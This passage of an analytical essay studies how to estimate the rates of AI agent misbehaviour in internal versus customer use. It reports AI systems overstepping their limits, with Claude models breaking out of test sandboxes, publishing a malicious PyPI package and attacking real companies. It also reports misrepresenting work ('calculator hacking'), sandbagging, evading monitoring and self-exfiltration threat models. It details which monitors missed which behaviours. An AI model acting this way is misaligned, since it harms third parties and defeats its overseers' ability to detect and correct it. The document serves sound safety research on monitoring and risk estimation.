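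Staff could apply the method to the 3,000 examined episodes in the example by replaying each one 100 times with simulated tools, which would take 300,000 agent runs. An attempt might occur in 2 per cent of an episode's replays even though the original contained none, and the developer would learn about a risk that counting only the original attempts would miss. The method wouldn't help the developer apply customer rates to internal use, because Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when it changes.

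### Predicting rates from real traffic

A more direct test is to forecast how often a new model will misbehave among real users, then compare the forecast with the actual rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a different model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. The share of bad replies was the forecast. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and revised those forecasts after the model's release, before looking at the real rates.

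OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

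They also compared their forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. Among the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by at least half, it was closer for 8. A developer with good records on the previous model therefore gains most from simulation when the new model behaves differently, but the developer cannot know in advance whether it will.

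The study separated two sources of error that matter when applying rates from one setting to another. It measured the error from unrealistic simulation by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, and the error from changes in what users asked by comparing old conversations with new ones. Unrealistic simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

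That is encouraging for the transfer formula, but the users changed little, because both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT, a few months apart. The main study excluded traffic from employees, business subscribers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it left out nearly everything that would resemble internal use.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The bound for new kinds of misbehaviour was weaker, at about 1 in 35,000. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 233,000, but Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably recognise a new pattern only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such patterns. Under the same assumptions, the 3,000 clean episodes in the example would rule out only rates above about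 1 in 150, or 333 attempts in 50,000 episodes. An obvious theft of credentials might be noticed the first time, but subtle damage to an experiment might not.

### Have any forecasts crossed from customers to internal use?

No published study has predicted a developer's internal rate from customer records and then checked the prediction. The closest test of carrying rates from one population to another used public chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) started with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

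The public chats were surprisingly good predictors for ordinary conversation. Across all categories, 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting which tasks the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to the lack of such work in WildChat, where two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user. In the transfer formula's terms, there was too little overlap. They also didn't reweight the raw rates, so we can't tell from the study how much of the error reweighting could have removed.

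OpenAI has forecast rates of misbehaviour in internal use, but from internal data. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 of its employees' Codex runs, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses, a third model did little better than chance at telling the real run from the replay. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the replays were similar to those in real internal use. These results suggest that replays can predict agents' behaviour, at least when the starting tasks come from the same setting.

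OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's replayed runs at severity 3, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Severity 3 includes deleting data without approval and disabling monitoring systems. No run by either model reached severity 4. OpenAI reserves that level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, so it is the closest to sabotage.

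By the rule of three, that result puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000, or 55 per million tasks, on the rate at which the monitor would give Astra's runs this rating. The bound applies only to tasks like those in the sample. OpenAI could replay a task only if it could reconstruct the files the agent had worked with, and work on live clusters or access systems may be harder to reconstruct than ordinary coding. If so, the sample would contain too few of the episodes that matter most. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original runs, so it may have behaved differently from how it would in real work.

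OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes the company's internal results as an additional signal about internal risk "rather than [...] a direct measure of external deployment safety", because the mix of work differs between internal and external use. The same objection applies to using customer rates to estimate internal ones.

Properly testing whether customer rates predict internal ones has recently become more practical. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended misalignment monitoring to all customer use involving tools, with a system modelled on its internal one. OpenAI could group episodes in both settings by task, access and supervision, use the customer groups to predict the internal rate of severity 3 flags, and compare that prediction with the observed internal rate. Severity 3 flags are common enough for this comparison. If they occurred in 0.063 per cent of actual internal episodes,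 as in Astra's replays, 100,000 episodes would contain about 63. A large error for groups present in both settings would mean that the model's propensity to take flagged actions, or the monitor's ability to detect them, differs between the settings. That would also be a reason to distrust predictions from customer use about rarer and more serious internal actions.

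## Checking the estimate against incidents and monitoring records

An estimate of harmful attempts implies how many a developer should find in its own records. Suppose an analyst predicts 25 independent attempts, and monitoring examines 40 per cent of the episodes and catches half of the attempts in them. The developer should then find about five. If the estimate were right, the chance of finding none would be less than 1 per cent, so an empty record would count against it. If monitoring examined only 4 per cent of the episodes, that chance would be 61 per cent, and an empty record would be only weak evidence against the estimate.

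The best-documented incidents so far come from cybersecurity tests, not from internal or customer use. In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during such tests. The models had orders to attack something, so the frequency of these cases doesn't indicate how often agents used by staff or customers misbehave. But Anthropic published enough about them to show how much a rate per run can differ from a rate per opportunity, and how easily a search can miss a case.

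### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the cases, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds the fourth. All began as capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill in which the model must find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, built them all. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

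Mythos 5 decided early on that the internet it could reach was simulated. After many hours it managed to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company in four runs. In another case, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, broke into a stranger's system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

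In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration had disabled the abort command. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

The victims were little help in finding these cases. Anthropic managed to reach two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

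Anthropic began looking because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, explains that the models were trying to get the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Good Morning America quoted OpenAI's main lesson, that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

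Pistillo and colleagues also cite press reports about Google and Meta. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known breakout by Google's AI. The BBC reported that Meta had become the latest firm to say its AI had hacked another company. These reports count victims but give no denominator, so an analyst cannot calculate a rate from them.

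Pistillo and colleagues attribute this year's incidents to internal deployment. This is correct for the four Anthropic cases in that the developer was running the models, but those cases belong with test and training runs rather than everyday staff use. OpenAI's models created their own opportunity by breaking out, while the Claude models found an open path to the internet. In a test like OpenAI's, a more capable model may have more opportunities than a weaker one, even if both are equally inclined to take them.

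### From 1 in 23,500 to four in five

By the end of July, Anthropic had found six offending runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. It later recreated the critical features of the incidents in a simulation, with a fake internet and tasks that a model could solve only by going outside its stated limits. In 82 per cent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

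The figures of 1 in 23,500 and 82 per cent differ by a factor of about 19,000, but they are consistent. Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong. If Claude took 82 per cent of its opportunities, only about seven runs would have had to present one. Its propensity would be 1 in 23,500 if every run presented an opportunity.

Anthropic's description of the sample doesn't settle which is closer. Anthropic says that in all 141,006 runs Claude "could have obtained internet access". That might mean every run had an open path to the internet, or only that nobody could rule one out. The four cases suggest that access alone was rarely enough to cause an incident. In at least three of them, the model had made no progress against its assigned target or could no longer reach it. The most informative denominator would therefore be the number of runs with both an open path and a blocked task, but Anthropic's accounts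 don't include it.

The replication can't give an average propensity either, because Anthropic chose the scenario after Mythos 5 had failed in a similar situation. In an invented example, agents meet 1,000 kinds of opportunity equally often. They take 80 per cent of the opportunities of one kind and none of the others, so their average propensity is 0.08 per cent. Any incident must come from that one kind, and a replication of it would measure 80 per cent, a thousand times the average.

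Anthropic's simulation probably raised the rates further, because an AI auditor controlled the environment and tried to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic expects a fixed environment to produce lower rates. It does not know how often the conditions for misbehaviour, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in deployment.

Choosing a scenario because one model failed in it also tends to make the other models look safer than they are. Anthropic had nine models continue three of the incident transcripts from just before a harmful step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 backed off least often, in about 23 per cent of replays, while Opus 5 always backed off. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, Opus 4.7 backed off least often. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never backed off, while Mythos 5 backed off about 38 per cent of the time. An analyst who had seen only the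 Mythos 5 transcript would have thought Opus 5 far safer than its behaviour on the research model's transcript suggests.

Mythos 5's own rate also depended heavily on the scenario. When it could not complete coding and data tasks without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, it tried to cross in 59 per cent of runs. In a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, it never attacked. To average the rates of 82, 59 and 0 per cent, an analyst would need to know how often each situation occurs in real work, which no simulation can measure.

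### Editing the evidence

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) It said that the prompts had told Claude there was no internet access, so Claude believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems it encountered were simulated. In September Anthropic revised this explanation, and it now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

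One experiment behind the revision tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies classified 79 per cent of the results as likely to have come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1 per cent that way.

The researchers then edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of replays in which it said that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the sandbox at much the same rate, around 45 per cent. When they added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet, no replay continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent the model looked for a simulated way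 to upload the package.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already treated its target as a real company, and adding a record of a long-established business barely changed its behaviour. It engaged with the target in 67 per cent of replays with the record and 69 per cent without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and in most of those replays the model only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

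The research model stopped less reliably in the replays than its original run suggested. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that this model, its most recent, was the one that recognised a real target and stopped. When researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when its instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

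These experiments are limited because another model simulated the tool results in longer replays, language models graded most of the outcomes, and each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between edited and unedited versions than in the absolute rates.

The differences are useful for defining strata. Permission, a working exit and a solvable task all affected what the models did, so two groups of episodes with similar tasks and access may still have different propensities if only one has clear limits and a way to stop. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90 per cent of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Internal agents that work for many hours on one early instruction could therefore behave worse than customers' agents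 that receive the same instruction in a short session.

The revision also affects whether the runs count as sabotage, which excludes honest mistakes. Under the July explanation, most or all of them would be mistakes. The September explanation makes it harder to call them mistakes, although Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The same transcripts contain no cases of sabotage if the analyst treats recklessness as a mistake, and up to seven if the analyst treats it as sabotage. A developer that reports incident counts should state how it classified recklessness, and should not rely on the agent's own account of its motives.

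### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic did its first search quickly because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. It used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, and the Opus 4.6 case was among them. The first search had missed that case because the agent never examined the run.

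Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. The sources included its red team (staff who test models by attacking them), many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, to Claude for a second scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

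That is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in these records. But finding four known incidents again is a weak test of how many unknown ones the search would catch. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

The result also leaves out milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described several, including one kind in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. Some came from internal use, which makes them relevant here, but Anthropic groups them by type of action, and comparing the settings would require separate counts for evaluations and internal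 use.

The two searches produce very different rates from almost the same incidents:

| Denominator | Number | Offending runs | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts escalated to the second scan | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The rate falls by a factor of about 2,900 from the top row to the bottom row, although the agents' behaviour is the same. The wider search included many tasks that may never have offered a path to the internet, and a developer could lower the rate further by adding more such tasks. The 9.2 million escalated transcripts are not a count of opportunities either, because a web address in a transcript does not prove that the agent could open it.

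The numerator also depends on how an analyst counts events. Opus 4.7's four runs used the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they might count as one event. The July figure would then be three in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000. With so few events, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000.

Outsiders also cannot calculate a rate for any one model. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. Mythos 5's rate would be 1 in 1,000 if only 1,000 of those runs had used it, but 1 in 50,000 if 50,000 had. The office also asked whether there had been any incidents besides the three, and there had.

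### Coverage and human review

Both searches examined old records. Routine monitoring should have found the break-ins sooner, but Anthropic admits that its monitoring had a gap in evaluations, especially those run with third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed until July. The January case took about seven months to find.

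Coverage of internal use also varied. According to Anthropic's August risk report, one monitor examined a quarter of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic that involved tools. Because it was 125 times as likely to examine an action in the first group, the combined number of flags would mostly reflect how heavily each group was sampled. Dividing each group's count by its sampling rate would correct this, but a single flag in the 0.2 per cent sample would then represent 500, with a very wide margin of error.

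On 31 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that checks evaluations in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also said it had expanded its offline monitoring, which checks transcripts after the event, to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. By September it said the monitoring covered nearly all internal agent use.

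Wider coverage should lead to more recorded attempts even if the agents behave as before. If coverage rose from 10 to 95 per cent and nothing else changed, the number would be 9.5 times as high. The blocking classifier lowers some counts, because it ends an episode at the first attempt and so prevents any later ones. Counting the episodes with at least one attempt avoids this second problem, so it is the better measure for comparing records from before and after the change.

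People see very little of this material directly. The 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff review each week amount to about one for every 2,000 flags on its most-used internal platform, and one for every one to two million of the transcripts that Pistillo and colleagues inferred. Software filters and summarises the flags first, so the low share is not alarming in itself, but the detection rate depends on every stage before a person looks. In a hypothetical case where the first monitor flags 80 per cent of harmful attempts, the filter passes on half of those, and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of what reaches them, the combined detection rate is 36 per cent.

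Anthropic's real figure is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues quote its statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. They suggest that companies plant harmless copies of serious flaws in agents' work, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, and publish the share that both monitors and reviewers miss. This would measure the whole chain, but only for the kinds of flaw that companies plant. Anthropic has also proposed that developers publish measurements of how well they oversee their agents.

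Reviewing flags and stopping an agent also take time. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them at 50 a week would take people almost two years, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency. In one case at OpenAI, monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours. An attempt like this counts as detected even though the agent had hours in which it might have succeeded.

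### When one setting is watched more closely

In this invented example, agents make the same number of attempts in both settings, but the developer monitors its own agents much more closely:

| | Internal use | Customer use |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Actual attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Coverage | 90% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Recorded attempts | 54 | 3 |

Internal use appears 18 times as bad. Even if customers' agents made ten times as many attempts, the developer would record only 30 of them and still conclude that its own agents were worse. Dividing the recorded attempts by coverage and detection rate recovers the true numbers, but only if the analyst knows both. If the customer detection rate could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent, the three recorded attempts could represent 60 to 300 actual attempts, before allowing for chance.

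The detection rate also depends on what the agent does. Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the first three incidents. The auto mode that checks agents' actions in Claude Code would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The offline monitor tested, part of the system Anthropic uses for internal agents, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It flagged only around 1 per cent of Mythos 5's and would probably have missed that incident, which worries Anthropic most. A single detection rate for "harmful attempts" would hide these differences, and a correction based on the Opus 4.7 case would badly undercount runs like Mythos 5's.

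In customer use, the instructions for the same tasks would have triggered the classifiers that screen released models for cyberattacks within the first 7,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The developer's records would then show a blocked request instead of a break-in. Low numbers of such attacks among customers are therefore partly due to safeguards that stop the model before it has an opportunity to attack. They are little evidence of how likely the model is to attack in work where those classifiers are switched off.

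In its August risk report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage". That may well be correct, given what internal agents can access. Recorded attempts could support this judgment only if the counts were corrected for how often attempts are detected in each setting.

### Would it happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic believes that the misbehaviour in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It adds that the safeguards on its released models would provide a layer of defence that the tests lacked. The wider search gives some support to the first claim, since it covered many other kinds of transcript and all four incidents came from one partner's cyber exercises. The editing experiments also support it. Clear limits sharply reduced the behaviour, and people who give an agent routine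 work have no reason to tell it that the real internet is fake.

Yet Anthropic also reports that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested the model in a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Even when the audits detected a difference, it was small. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked a task. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned than later models.

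The two statements are compatible, because a model can behave badly in a situation that ordinary work seldom produces. But the audits failed because Anthropic had not foreseen which situation would matter, and a forecast about ordinary use requires the same foresight. The sandbox simulations, which used software engineering, data and machine-learning work, and server maintenance, suggest that a model can try to cross the boundary without being told to attack. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent of runs, more often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic concluded that the behaviour is not unique to cyber settings. Mythos 5.1 never tried, so newer models may have improved a great deal, at least in this scenario.

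Anthropic's claim is therefore most convincing for customers who use released models with all their safeguards. It is weaker for the partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and for Anthropic's own staff, some of whom ask models to probe the company's sandboxes for weaknesses. Blocked tasks are also a normal part of engineering. Anthropic could test its claim by sampling internal and customer coding episodes in which the agent could not finish its task within its permissions. It could then use the same monitor and human checks on both to count how often the agent exceeded those permissions. For customers, Anthropic would need a way to run these checks without reading private data.

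## Judging a developer's case about internal use

A developer's safety case combines access lists, test results and monitoring records into an argument that its own use of a model is safe enough. The most detailed published example is the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July 2026 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low. Anthropic had previously rated it very low, and thezvi notes that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating.

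### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Honest mistakes do not count. The company then tries to judge how much catastrophic harm to expect in total from such computations, excluding harm that its staff and safeguards would prevent.

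Most of the argument concerns three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is what Anthropic already has reason to think its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour in a broad range of situations, so it should show up in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic counts the unknown kinds only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of its eight pathways to catastrophe. For each kind it multiplies three factors:

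expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm not prevented

The factors have verbal ratings:

| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if it exists | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No claim that it is low | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Unlikely, with less confidence | Low | Likely |

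Two further terms cover harm by routes outside the eight pathways and misalignment that somebody plants on purpose. Anthropic argues that its staff have thought carefully about possible routes, and that few people would have both the skill and the motive to plant something catastrophic. It believes its arguments probably still support an overall rating of "very low". Thezvi objects that the total risk cannot be lower than any of its parts, and Anthropic rates one part, planted misalignment, as "low".

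The formula has no separate term for opportunities. A model with ten opportunities for sabotage and a model with ten million could have the same probability of being misaligned, so the formula can only account for the difference in its harm term, where a reader cannot see it. This makes it hard to tell how the rating would change if Anthropic doubled its internal use or gave its agents wider permissions.

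For pervasive misalignment, nearly everything depends on the words "very unlikely", because Anthropic does not argue that the harm would be small and is only moderately confident of preventing it. It has four reasons for thinking such misalignment very unlikely:

- Earlier Claude models, which had similar training, showed no sign of it.
- When staff deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misbehaviour was easy to see. Anthropic has become less confident in this evidence since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.
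- A training process is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment of the new models found nothing of the kind.

Anthropic rates each reason as making severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them to reach "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they could fail separately. But two of them, the record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones, depend on the assumption that a misaligned model could not hide. Anthropic states this assumption as its Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Its evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning opaquely, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

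An invented example shows how much depends on Claim 1. Suppose an analyst gives severe pervasive misalignment a 5 per cent chance before any tests, and the tests would reveal it 95 per cent of the time. If the tests come back clean, the chance falls to 0.26 per cent. If the model could hide its misalignment well enough to pass 70 per cent of the time, the chance after a clean result would be 3.6 per cent, about 14 times as high. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

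Anthropic's case for expecting little harm from context-dependent misalignment is weaker, as the company says. Its main argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough. Thezvi doubts that this kind of misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the trigger could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or that it has a lot to gain. Both conditions could arise more often in internal use than in customer use.

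### Would anyone notice repeated attempts?

Anthropic argues that a model inclined to cause harm that staff could still reverse would probably try many times. Many of the attempts would happen where monitoring operates, the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff could then limit the damage. This argument covers internal use, except for deliberately poor work on safety research, which Anthropic treats separately.

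If attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − coverage × detection rate)^attempts

If coverage is 25 per cent and the detection rate is 40 per cent, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is 65 per cent after ten attempts and 99.5 per cent after fifty. If coverage is 0.2 per cent instead, the chance is only 4 per cent after fifty attempts, and it takes about 3,700 attempts to reach 95 per cent.

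The two coverage figures, for common coding agents and for most other traffic, apply to only one Anthropic monitor, and overall coverage was better. According to passages that thezvi quotes, a second monitor covered most internal users' output whenever the model reasoned at length before answering. It covered all such output from the most common agent software and 5 per cent of the rest that showed signs of tool use. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

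The detection rate may be the weaker part. The filter between the monitors and the human reviewers cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases.

Attempts also may not be independent. A monitor that misses one kind of sabotage will tend to miss it every time, as the very different results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 suggest. Suppose a monitor catches half of the attempts of a familiar kind and 1 per cent of those of an unfamiliar kind, and the analyst thinks each kind equally likely. The average detection rate is 25.5 per cent, which would give a 99.7 per cent chance of catching at least one of twenty independent attempts. If the model sticks to one kind, the chance falls to 59 per cent, because twenty unfamiliar attempts would all go unnoticed more than four times in five.

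A capable model also might not make repeated attempts. Thezvi expects that a model that understood the consequences of being caught would wait until it was likely to succeed, just as people often avoid a gamble they can take only once. He also doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour Anthropic already sees and tolerates. If reviewers see agents use credentials without permission every week, they may mistake the first step of a theft for another routine violation.

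Repetition helps least against self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployments, where one success may be enough. Anthropic argues separately that staff would probably catch and contain these. Thezvi is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little damage.

### Is customer use less risky?

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use because external use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. External use would therefore offer fewer opportunities for harm, with fewer episodes and less dangerous access or autonomy in each. Anthropic calls mitigation "likely" for internal use and only "somewhat likely" for external use, so its claim does not depend on external use being better protected.

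"Smaller in volume" would be surprising if it referred to all customers, and Anthropic has published no total that would allow a comparison. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to the report's two external pathways, which concern other AI developers and major governments. A reviewer should ask which volume Anthropic means, because millions of customer episodes involving spreadsheets would hardly affect either pathway.

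The best argument for Anthropic's view is that internal agents have access to successor models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. An agent that writes training data can affect every model trained on that data, while damage to a customer's database usually stays there. Some internal agents also work unattended.

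Internal agents may also run on newer or less restricted models. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. During those six weeks, there could be no customer evidence about the new model, however much there was about older ones. Delaney and colleagues add that insiders may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

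But agents in a ministry or at a rival AI developer could do serious harm without access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic has limited visibility into what they do there. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which was about Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers wanted Anthropic to state its assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards that might give it more opportunities for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. The company's conclusion depended on this assumption, which it had included in its 2025 pilot report but left out of the Opus 4.6 report.

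In another invented example, a rival's agents run a tenth as many episodes as Anthropic's own, with half as many opportunities for harm in each. Attempts succeed three times as often because fewer people are watching. If propensity and severity are equal, the expected harm at the rival is 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 times that at Anthropic. If the rival instead ran half as many episodes, with the same number of opportunities in each as Anthropic's, the ratio would be 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, and the expected harm would be greater at the rival. A single large customer could therefore reverse the comparison, even if every other customer used Claude for harmless work.

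The comparison also depends on which harms are listed. None of the eight pathways covers an attack on an ordinary company's systems, although the summer's break-ins harmed such companies. Thezvi finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threat models, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. If Anthropic included them, customer use would probably account for a larger part of the total, since any customer's agent with internet access can reach other people's systems. The size of the increase would depend on the safeguards that block such attacks in released models.

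Problems that start in customer use could also spread to a developer's internal agents. In its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that staff would probably notice harmful information spreading among hundreds of internal agents. It did not think this was true of outside deployments, where such information might spread first and then reach agents at Anthropic. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its report, but an agent that reads the public web is still exposed to whatever customers' agents have written there.

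Anthropic is probably right about harm to its own successor models, because hardly any customers have the access required. Its broader claim depends on how well it knows how rival developers and governments use Claude. That claim also concerns opportunities more than propensity, so the rate of misbehaviour in customers' use would not settle whether it is true.

### METR's reviews in March and October

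Two METR reviews, seven months apart, reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR had seen the full text, including the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

METR thought the alignment assessment might have missed misbehaviour, because models can recognise artificial scenarios and some low-severity misbehaviour had already gone undetected. It therefore only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic on diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and sabotage of government decisions, where Anthropic's argument relied on this assessment. METR was also uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden misaligned goals. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade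 monitoring under certain test conditions.

METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of limits on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

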